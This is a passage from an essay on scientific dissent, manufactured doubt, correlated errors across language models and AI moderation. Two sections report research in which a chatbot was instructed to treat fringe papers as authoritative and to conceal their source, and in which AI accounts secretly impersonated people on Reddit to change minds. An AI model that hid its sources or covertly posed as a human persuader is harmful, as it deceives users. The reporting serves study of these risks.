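Journalists can produce the same effect while trying to be fair. Grimes (2019) argues that applying balance too rigidly in science reporting has severely harmed health and the environment, because it gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones.

### Manufactured doubt

Some dissent exists because somebody paid for it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm in 1953 and began funding research to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. The companies only had to maintain doubt, not win the argument, and a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product." Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) dates the resulting dispute from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s.

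Oreskes and Conway found some of the same people in the dispute over global warming. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had overseen research grants for a tobacco company, helped found the Marshall Institute, a think tank that later questioned climate science. Other groups joined in, including the Heartland and Cato institutes. Oreskes and Conway called the result a "scientific Potemkin Village", a phrase the Social Science Research Council repeats in its account of these groups.

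In 2015 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled how one biased participant affects a field of honest scientists. The simulated scientists choose between two treatments, one of which is better. Each scientist tries whichever treatment currently looks better, shares the results with colleagues and updates on theirs. Holman and Bruner then added an agent who backs the worse treatment regardless of the evidence and reports results skewed in its favour. Because the skewed results keep arriving, the honest scientists never settle on the better treatment.

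When Holman and Bruner let the scientists in the model choose whom to trust, the scientists gradually gave less weight to colleagues whose results looked unlikely given their own, and eventually ignored the biased agent. But a field with a shared mistake would treat an honest dissenter the same way. In 1982 the results from Perth looked very unlikely to gastroenterologists. Marshall, like the biased agent, would not change his mind, so stubbornness doesn't show which dissenters are biased. Marshall differed from the biased agent in that Skirrow got the same result in a laboratory Marshall did not control.

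### The search for a filter

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, proposed a rule for separating useful dissent from the damaging kind. They had studied the attacks on the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes that showed a sharp recent rise in temperature. Two critics from outside climate science disputed the graph, and climate scientists soon answered them. The *Wall Street Journal* still ran a sympathetic article about one of the critics, and in 2005 a US congressman cited the article in letters demanding that Mann and others hand over data, computer code and lists of funders. Mann had to hire lawyers. The National Academy of Sciences later reported high confidence in the finding for the past 400 years and less confidence for earlier centuries.

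Biddle and Leuschner identify two ways dissent can hinder knowledge. Scientists spend time answering objections they have already answered, and others may avoid a subject or soften their conclusions for fear of attack. The evidence for lost time is strong, but the evidence for softened conclusions is only suggestive. Official climate reports have tended to underestimate sea-level rise, which ordinary scientific caution could also explain.

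On their account, dissent from a hypothesis holds back knowledge when all of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field.
3. The research spares producers from false alarms by exposing the public to missed dangers.
4. False alarms and missed dangers fall largely on different people.

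Studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, show how research can break a standard in this way. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, the hormone the chemical resembles. By contrast, sloppy work against Einstein's theory of relativity is merely bad science. No one stands to lose a fortune if the theory is right, so physicists don't face hearings over it.

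The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think no such rule can reliably identify harmful dissent. Miller reports their objection that Biddle and Leuschner's rule misses two of the clearest cases. Denying that HIV causes AIDS and calling childhood vaccines unsafe both go against drug companies' interests, so this dissent does not protect producers. They also object that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone broke a standard, because one group treats as evidence what the other dismisses as noise. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that their conditions were sufficient, not that they were necessary. But a moderator who relied on those conditions would still let through the claims about HIV and vaccines, which are among the most dangerous in medicine.

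Simpler rules for filtering out bad dissent do no better. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann's 2018 book, notes that excluding people with a financial stake would remove Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the industry. Excluding people who lack the right credentials also removes useful critics. *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (Intemann and de Melo-Martín, 2014) also rejects judging dissenters by whether they respond to criticism or by whether they share some standards with their opponents. Their *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, from the same year, calls targeting dissent as an obstacle to public policy "both misguided and dangerous".

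They would rather build public trust in science, so that bad dissent would have little effect. Their main example is Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who distrusted mainstream AIDS research, partly because he suspected the scientists of racism, and consulted dissenters instead. Furman estimates that 330,000 deaths could have been avoided. Trust might well have prevented them, but it takes years to build, and a platform has to decide about a post today.

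Miller tries to improve the filter by counting dissent as inappropriate if an illegitimate political process produced it, if it spreads the risks of error unfairly, or if its standards of evidence make some results almost impossible to reach. In his example of the third problem, a researcher saw nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize die after eight days, then ran a second study, stopped recording at seven days and declared the maize safe. A regulator with the study's records can detect this. The legitimacy and fairness criteria are much harder to apply, and Miller leaves them to political debate.

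De Melo-Martín and Intemann seem to be right that nobody has a reliable filter, but a designer can do a lot without one. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017) argues that the harm depends on skewed research and effective public dissemination. A platform can rarely tell whether research is skewed, but it has a lot of influence over dissemination. It can choose how many people see a claim, and which people, before anyone knows whether the claim is true.

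### Fringe chatbots and fake minorities

AI makes it easier to make a weak claim look authoritative. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. They gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, an archive of alternative science, on either gravitational waves or the fine-structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism). They told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and the rest of the work took a few more hours.

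Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, the unaltered model scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the altered model scored between 0 and 2. The altered model said that such waves exist when asked, but described them as oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum, not as ripples in spacetime. The team members who were not physicists could not tell the good answers from the bad.

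This is evidence that someone can deliberately lead a chatbot astray in a weekend. It does not show that the mere existence of fringe papers has the same effect. The unaltered model sided with the experts, even though its training text probably included plenty of odd physics. The instruction to conceal viXra may have done as much damage as the papers, because it hid the source of the chatbot's claims, which is a reader's main clue to their reliability.

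Software can fake dissenters as well as science. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. One posed as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. That is a minority view among Black people, so readers might take it especially seriously from him. An unpublished draft reported that the accounts changed minds at least three times as often as human commenters. That figure calls for caution because the forum's users arrive willing to be persuaded. Still, the accounts ran for months before the researchers told the moderators.

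Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that coordinated groups of such accounts could make one operator's opinion look like agreement among many independent people. The experiments on minority influence suggest why this might work. Moscovici's actors swayed more people when they never wavered, and Centola's groups switched to a new name once about a quarter of members insisted on it. An operator can make every account unwavering and run as many as the platform fails to detect. The number of accounts behind a claim is therefore poor evidence that anyone believes it, whereas a data set that strangers can check is equally useful whoever posted it.

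### Working out the threshold

The worse a mistake would be, the surer people need to be before they accept a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner, whose work Biddle and Leuschner build on, illustrated this by comparing a drug that may have serious side effects with a batch of belt buckles that may have defects. The same reasoning gives a threshold for letting a claim through.

Let p be the chance that the claim is right, B the benefit of carrying it if it is right, and H the harm of carrying it if it is wrong. Carrying it does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that B/H has to exceed (1 − p)/p. If 1% of claims are right, there are 99 false claims for each correct one, so the benefit of carrying a correct claim has to be more than 99 times the harm of carrying a false one.

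B is only the difference that carrying the claim makes. If Marshall was right that someone else would have found the ulcer bacterium within about five years, publishing his paper gained about five years of better treatment, not the whole value of the cure.

A cheap first check can greatly lower the threshold for how valuable a correct claim must be to justify letting dissent through. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are right, and the check passes 90% of correct claims and 5% of false ones. Then 9 correct claims and about 50 false ones get through. Before counting the cost of checking, a correct claim has to do only 5.5 times as much good as the harm done by a false one, C. The platform makes about 111 checks for each correct claim it finds, so if a check costs a hundredth of C, the threshold rises to 6.6. If a check costs as much as C, the threshold rises to about 117, which is worse than the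 99 it would be with no check.

Under limited exposure, the platform first shows the claim to a small group of people who could judge it. If this causes 1% of the harm of full circulation and keeps half of the benefit, the threshold is 99 × 0.01/0.5, or about 2.

| Share of claims that are right | Show to everyone | Test first (before the cost of testing) | Show to a small, qualified group |
|---|---|---|---|
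| 10% | 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 99 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 56 | 20 |

*How many times the cost of a false claim a correct one must be worth. The error rates and exposure figures are invented.*

Both methods can go wrong. If the quick check only tests whether a claim agrees with the experts, it will reject almost every correct heterodox claim, and the 90% figure will not hold. It has to test whether the evidence exists and whether someone else could repeat the work. The checker also needs to know the field. Collins and colleagues gave several chatbots a made-up discovery involving a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun, and only one or two pointed out that neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. Newer models may do better, but a buyer should test them on planted errors first.

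Showing dissent to a small audience is only safe if no member can do much damage alone, as Mbeki could. It helps if they see the majority's reasons alongside the dissent. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* supports a version of this for expert committees, which would publish minority reports much as US Supreme Court justices publish dissenting opinions.

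### A vaccine rumour and a theory in geology

Suppose a geologist posts a new theory of how a mountain range formed. Perhaps 200 colleagues would each lose an hour if it is wrong, but it might save the field 50,000 hours of work on the old theory if it is right. The possible saving is 250 times the possible loss, so the post is worth showing to everyone who wants it even if only 1% of such theories are right.

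Now suppose a parent posts that a new vaccine is injuring babies. If widely shared, a correct warning would prevent 100 serious injuries and a false one would cause 10 by leading parents to refuse the vaccine, a ratio of only 10. At a base rate of 1%, sharing every such post widely would prevent an average of one injury per post and cause 9.9. If a safety office with the error rates above checks the posts first, the averages fall to 0.9 prevented and about 0.5 caused. Some injuries will happen while the office works, but even if the delay loses a third of the benefit, the warnings would still prevent more injuries than they cause.

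Because few vaccine rumours prove true, they should go to somebody who can check them quickly rather than be buried. In 1999 the American system for reporting vaccine side effects received 15 reports of a bowel blockage in babies given a new vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection. Officials suspended the vaccine in July, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Studies after the suspension put the risk at about one extra case in 10,000 babies. The people who filed those reports did not need a large audience, only an office that would count the reports.

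### Criteria for a decision

The designer should first ask what a reader who believed the claim would do, and who would be harmed if it were false. If nobody would do anything drastic, the claim can circulate without a check. Ines's post about bees is a little riskier, since a reader might lose hives, but the harm would fall mostly on readers who chose to follow her advice. The case for testing a claim before it circulates widely is much stronger when it could harm people who had no choice, such as babies too young for a vaccine.

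Whether a mistake can be undone matters for platforms as well as dissenters. A beekeeper who stops feeding syrup one autumn can start again the next, but a child who catches measles may suffer permanent harm. A platform can easily lift a temporary limit on a post's reach if the claim holds up, but by then the author may have stopped trying. So a limit should have an end date, and someone should be assigned to review the claim before then.

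How to treat a claim before it is tested depends on how hard the test is to run. If forty hives and a winter would settle the question, running the test makes more sense than arguing about whether Ines is a crank. If a test would cost millions, a small qualified audience may be the best anyone can offer until someone finds a cheaper one. Some claims have no decisive test, including most claims about how people ought to live. Mill's arguments are strongest for these claims, which a filter that requires proof would never let through.

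Being open about evidence and funding should help a claim reach a wider audience. Funding alone should not disqualify anyone, since drug companies helped to spread the correct account of ulcers. But readers who know who paid can look harder at the choices that money tends to influence, such as the strain of rat or the day recording stopped. People who fear punishment may have good reason to hide their names, so a platform should ask for their data before their identity. Ines could post anonymously and still say that she had nine hives, how many survived, and that she had run out of syrup.

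## Keeping judgements independent and rival ideas under test

A group that hears a challenge to its beliefs can still fail to correct itself. Its members may all rely on the same faulty source, or they may drop the rival idea before they have enough evidence to judge it. Mathematicians and philosophers have modelled both failures, and AI systems that millions of people consult can make either more likely.

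### Condorcet's jury theorem

People's judgements are independent to the degree that their errors do not come from a common source. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed majority votes on questions with two possible answers. He showed that if every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one voter's error makes nobody else's more likely, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

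Suppose the beekeepers' association asks 101 members whether autumn syrup helps. Each judges only from their own hives and has a 60% chance of being right. A correct majority needs 51 votes, and on average about 61 members vote correctly, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than its members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each member has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding members makes a wrong result even more likely. The same thing happens when members share a mistake. If they all learned from the same handbook and it is wrong about syrup, most will be wrong about syrup, however sensible they are about everything else. A vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters share, so somebody has to notice it and get it tested, which is more likely when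 people have learned from different sources.

### When some voters copy an AI

Now suppose 20 of the 101 members stop looking at their hives and ask the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time on questions like this. Those 20 become better judges than their neighbours. But when the chatbot is wrong, all 20 vote wrong, and 51 of the other 81 members have to be right to outvote them. That happens only about a third of the time. If 40 members copy the chatbot, the rest almost never outvote them when it is wrong.

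| Members who copy the AI | Average accuracy of one member | Majority right when the AI is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | (no AI) | 98% |
| 20 | 64% | 34% | 87% |
| 40 | 68% | under 0.01% | 80% |

*Each member who does not copy is right 60% of the time, independently of the others and of the AI.*

Copying the chatbot makes individual members more accurate but the association less accurate. When 40 members copy it, the association is no more accurate than the chatbot alone, despite the other 61 votes. When 20 members copy it, the association's accuracy is 87%. Counting only the other 81 votes would raise this to about 97%, even though the 20 copiers are its best-informed voters.

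The chatbot's answer is still useful. The best weight for an independent voter is proportional to the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. Here, that gives the chatbot the weight of about 3.4 ordinary members, but when 20 members copy its answer, it is counted 20 times. A more accurate chatbot would also solve the problem, but it would have to be right about 97% of the time to leave the group no worse off with 20 copiers, and about 98% with 40.

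Each member has acted reasonably. A beekeeper deciding alone should follow a source that is right 80% of the time rather than a hunch that is right 60% of the time. The loss appears only when the association counts the members' answers as if they were independent.

### The effective number of judgements

People rarely copy a source outright. More often their errors overlap in part, because they read the same articles or trained at the same schools. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two people's errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. If every pair in a group of n has the same correlation, the effective number of judgements, meaning how many fully independent ones the group is worth, is

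n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from averaging. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance (a measure of an estimate's typical error) by n. If each pair of estimates has correlation ρ, averaging divides the variance only by n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), because it cannot cancel errors that the estimates share.

For 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. The first ten people account for 2.7 of this, and the other 990 add about 0.6. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group grows. Halving the correlation to 0.15 would double that limit to 6.7.

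### How much language models' errors overlap

Different companies' models share errors much more often than they would by chance, so an organisation that asks another company's model for a second opinion may get a less independent one than it expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. The comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On the second leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks. On the first, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

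Random picking is a weak baseline, because exam writers include wrong options that look right, and human candidates fall for the same ones. But tempting options do not easily explain why the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes but are more likely to share the ones they still make.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent, and the best single model did as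 well as the panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap more.

Kohli estimates that similar panels of people would be worth four to six judges. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A model that spotted something most annotators had missed would have been marked wrong, so the experiment cannot show how a panel treats a correct minority view.

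Buying from several companies helps less than a buyer might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs were all from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain part of the reason. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

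Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept about 4.2% of false claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 3.3%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation lowers it to 2.0%. A second model from another company is therefore a poor choice if it is also less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their internal activity for signs of whether they treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

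They also found a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. But the check misses any error that the models hold consistently. Two models trained on medical journals from 1975 would probably have accepted that acid causes most ulcers, denied that bacteria do, and so passed the check.

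For collective error correction, the average overlap between models' errors matters less than how often every model fails at once. A society needs only one source of doubt to begin a correction, so the dangerous questions are those on which no available model raises a doubt. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that average correlation cannot reveal how many such questions there are. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two of them. If either two models or none fail on each question, the three never fail together, but if either one model or all three fail on each question, they fail together a quarter of the time.

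Chen measured how often all models fail on the same question, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The rate estimated from correlations between pairs of models was a little over 2%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No method of choosing among these models' answers could have solved those 17 problems. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on these tasks, and that the gains came from combining models that fail on different questions rather than from adding more models.

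Letting models discuss a question can also destroy their initial independence. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, put groups of different models through several rounds of discussion. Mixing models brought only modest and inconsistent gains. Groups did much better when the most competent models had the most influence, and got steadily worse when less competent ones did. The models gave the same evidence more weight when it came from a high-status source, especially when the evidence was weak.

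### The case for and against monoculture

Monoculture means that many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even under ordinary conditions. The usual fear, borrowed from farming, is that one unexpected shock will make everyone who relies on it fail at once.

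In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up on a list that may be mistaken. If both use their own staff, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the staff and that each firm does best to use regardless of the other's choice, but when both use it, they make worse hires on average than if both had relied on their staff. The beekeepers who copied the chatbot were in much the same position.

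It is less clear how much damage this does. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the loss in the two-firm model is modest. They also cite a proof that if firms can freely choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and found that firms did worst when they all used one model and best when each used a different company's newest model. The newest models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random, but in this simulation accuracy mattered more than variety.

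Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a monoculture can contain variety. In their simulations, a single system that averaged the scores of many separately built algorithms made better hires than those algorithms did when different firms used them individually. Somebody would still have to pay to build the separate algorithms, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may not be practical.

Their defence is easier to make for hiring than for beliefs. Only one firm can hire a given person, so most firms have to look further down the list, and a firm that spots a neglected candidate makes money by hiring them. Nothing similar forces people to hold different beliefs. A billion people can hold the same mistaken view about diet, and someone who holds the correct one may have no way to profit from it.

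Monoculture may also affect what later models learn, since the web text developers train on now contains a good deal of AI writing. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models degrade less than one when trained on their own output. They split a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. Then they pooled the copies' output, divided it up again and retrained the copies on it, for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

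A single model did best at the start, because it was trained on all the text, but it deteriorated quickly. The 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best, and the best number rose to 16 when Hodel and West used a larger model with more text. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but several models still did better than one in the long run.

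These models had at most about 355 million adjustable numbers each, a tiny fraction of what a commercial chatbot has. Predicting Wikipedia is also only loosely related to knowing what is true. The models differed from one another because they had learned from separate texts, whereas commercial developers train largely on the same public web. Four chatbots from four companies may therefore offer less protection than four models did in the experiment.

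### Zollman's model of two treatments

Independent judges help a group partly because they keep trying different things. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model from economics to show what can happen when they stop. The model is based on the bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing two machines can learn how often each one pays out only by playing it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the model in detail.

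A group of doctors can use an old treatment that works 50% of the time or a new one. The new one in fact works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better. Those above 50% confidence give the new treatment to 1,000 patients, and those below 50% use the old one. All the doctors then update their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, following Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence), and choose again.

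Doctors already know how well the old treatment works, so all the new information comes from doctors who still believe in the new treatment and use it.

Suppose a doctor is 52% confident in the new treatment, and only 480 patients recover in a round, against the 501 expected. About one round in ten is at least that bad. By Bayes's rule, the doctor's confidence falls to 48%, and the doctor goes back to the old treatment. Even an ordinary round is a poor guide, since about 46% of rounds at these success rates point towards the wrong treatment.

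If every doctor sees every result, one run of bad luck can push everyone's confidence that the new treatment is better below 50%. Nobody then tries it again, so no further evidence can change their minds. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours in a ring, the bad results reach only a few of them, and the others keep testing the new treatment. Their later, better results can eventually persuade the rest to try it again. Zollman found that groups with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better treatment.

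Zollman called this feature of the slower groups transient diversity: rival ideas stay under test long enough for the group to find the better one, and then the group converges. Doctors who begin with very firm opinions can have the same effect as missing links between doctors. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warns against combining the two, because together they make the diversity "too stable" and the group may never agree.

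Hedden and Raghavan found a similar pattern in comparing one shared system with several separate ones. Their simulated users always choose whichever of two options has the better record. If everybody sees the same record, a bad start can lead them all to abandon the better option for good. If users belong to separate groups with separate records, each group has its own chance of avoiding the bad start. They prove that, over a long enough period, the separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence needed to identify the better option. They regard this as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but add that a little randomness, or a few users who ignore the advice, can be enough to prevent the problem.

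### Why cutting communication is poor advice

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that less communication between scientists helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the two treatments were nearly equal, the group was small, or each round produced little data. The simulations therefore don't support a general rule that scientists should talk to each other less. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the benefit shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%.

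In Zollman's original setting, the treatments are very hard to tell apart. A conventional medical trial would need about two million patients to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 50.1% from one of 50%. To distinguish 52.5% from 50%, it would need about 3,000, as many as three of the simulated doctors treat in a single round.

Isolation is also slow. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. In most fields, gaining less than one percentage point of reliability doesn't justify waiting 99 times as long, especially when patients are receiving the worse treatment in the meantime.

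Zollman's own example, ulcers, does not fit the hard case very well. The 1988 trial of antibiotics found such a large difference that a small study could have shown it decades earlier, if anyone had run one. The model applies better to a rare side effect that affects one baby in 10,000, because the difference in risk is tiny for each patient but the total harm across a country is large, and early data can easily mislead.

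Rosenstock and colleagues also object to the remedy, because it makes little sense to keep people from seeing existing data when good data are scarce. They suggest that some researchers should deliberately keep testing the less promising theory, and that a field should agree on how much evidence it needs before it accepts or drops a theory. A 2016 paper by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports deliberate testing. In their model, well-connected groups outperform poorly connected ones once each scientist spends enough effort on options that look worse. Connection also helped in the model with a biased agent described in the last section, because scientists with a larger number of honest colleagues have more evidence to set against skewed results.

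### Better ways to keep rival ideas under test

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, reviewed the modelling literature and found seven things that can keep rival ideas under consideration. These are weak communication, stubbornness, deliberate funding of risky work, confirmation bias (paying more attention to evidence that fits what people already believe), distrust between groups, companies keeping their results secret, and a dominant group ignoring what a marginalised group reports.

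Several ways of keeping rival ideas under test would be a mistake to encourage. When a company reads everyone's research but publishes none of its own, other scientists have less evidence, so they keep testing weak options for longer. The company learns from their wasted effort, and they gain nothing. Likewise, when a dominant group ignores a marginalised one, the marginalised group may come to know more, but the dominant group can stay wrong indefinitely.

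Diversity that lasts too long also does harm, because some people go on using the worse treatment and the community may split into camps that never agree. Companies that profit from doubt can also fund honest researchers whose work happens to favour them. So Wu and O'Connor look for methods that keep enough rival work going without hiding evidence or making anyone less reasonable.

The main proposal is for funding bodies to give most of their money to the most promising theories and keep a smaller, regular reserve for less promising ones. This copies a standard solution to the slot-machine problem, in which the gambler usually plays the machine with the best record but occasionally tries another. It works even if nobody believes the less promising theories, so a field can have diverse research even when all its members agree. The reserve should be larger where accuracy matters more than speed.

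Funders share the common opinion about what looks promising, which is a problem if that opinion is wrong. One way around this is a lottery, in which reviewers reject the clearly bad proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots for the rest. A strange but competent proposal then has a real chance of funding without having to persuade a panel. Wu and O'Connor also want rules that make companies share their research, and more support for scholars whose work others tend to overlook.

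Some researchers have to take on work that will probably fail, and a society should not depend on personal circumstances to supply them. In 1981 Marshall joined Warren partly because he needed a project and disliked the alternative. Wu and O'Connor suggest paying researchers who do such work for the extra risk to their careers, and giving long grants to laboratories whose equipment and skills make it hard to switch subjects.

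These proposals rest on simplified models. In a bandit problem, everyone can see whether a trial succeeded and agrees about what success means. Real scientists argue about both, and sometimes about whether a study tested the theory at all. The case for keeping a reserve is fairly solid, because some transient diversity was needed in every version of the model that Rosenstock and colleagues examined. But a funder can't use any of these models to decide whether the reserve should be 2% of the budget or 20%.

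### Design choices

An organisation that collects judgements should ask for them before people see an AI's answer, then record which model each person consults. Without that record, a beekeepers' association with 101 responses, for example, cannot tell whether they are 101 independent opinions or 61 independent opinions and 40 copies of a model's answer. With it, the association can count the copies as one source and weight that source by how often it is right.

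A buyer who wants several models to check each other should test them together on questions with known answers and count how many they all get wrong. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 questions, so the test need not be expensive. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of independent judges is less than half the actual number. The test should include mistakes that experts in the field once shared and have since corrected, though these will be easy for a model whose training data includes the correction. If every model fails the same questions, paying for another model will not help, and the money would be better spent on a different way of gathering evidence, such as laboratory tests, inspections or a field trial.

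Organisations should also keep decisions about what to test separate from people's beliefs about what works best. The doctors in Zollman's model go wrong because each tests only the treatment they currently prefer, so they stop gathering evidence about a treatment when they stop preferring it. An AI system that recommends the leading option to everyone could have the same effect on a much larger scale, since hardly anyone would then try the alternative and produce evidence about it. A planned trial with volunteers can supply that evidence openly while everyone else follows the best current advice. Secretly giving some users advice that the system rates as worse would be wrong in medicine and unwelcome almost anywhere else.

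The size of the trial should depend on the smallest difference worth finding. If 70% of fed hives survive the winter and 90% of unfed ones do, about 60 hives in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the figures are 80% and 85%, the college would need about 900 in each group, and a trial of forty hives would most likely miss it. The association should therefore decide in advance how many hives to count before dropping the question, so that one unlucky winter doesn't end the research and a few enthusiasts can't keep it going for thirty years.

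## Setting up AI moderation so that removals can be reversed

The college will run its trial only if the entomologist sees Ines's post, but a moderator can remove the post before anyone has counted a hive. Whoever sets up the moderation has to decide what counts as false and on whose authority, what to do about a false post, how sure the software must be before it acts, and when someone should look again. When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, the large platforms made the first three choices in a hurry and gave much less thought to the fourth.

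### Whose word counts

Platforms employ few people who can judge a medical claim, so they rely on others' judgement. Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described its method in a request for advice from the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation. From January 2020, it removed a health claim during a public health emergency if a leading health body judged that the claim was false and could directly contribute to imminent physical harm. It relied mainly on the World Health Organization (WHO) and the CDC. Before Covid, Meta had removed particular posts on local experts' advice, but never whole categories of false claims worldwide. By June 2022, it had a list of 80 false claims to remove.

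YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, stated the rule more broadly in April 2020. According to BBC's *Coronavirus*, she told CNN that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would break YouTube's policy.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem in this kind of arrangement. Developers have to trust the process that marks posts as misinformation to know that a marked post is misinformation, but they have to know that the marked posts are misinformation to know that the process is reliable. Only independent evidence can resolve this, and there may be very little of it in an emergency.

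A list of banned claims also loses detail. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* describes an exchange in which Meta asked a health authority whether it was false that Covid vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority answered that there was no evidence they did, but added that some people, especially young males, had developed inflammation of the heart muscle after vaccination. A moderator with a list can remove the heart attack claim much more easily than they can take the inflammation cases into account.

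### The claim that the virus was man-made

On 8 February 2021 Facebook (now Meta) began removing claims that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured". Rosen (2020) reports in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a company post that was later updated, that Facebook first consulted the WHO and other health organisations. Facebook dropped the ban 107 days later, on 26 May, because investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) links the timing to President Biden's announcement of an American inquiry.

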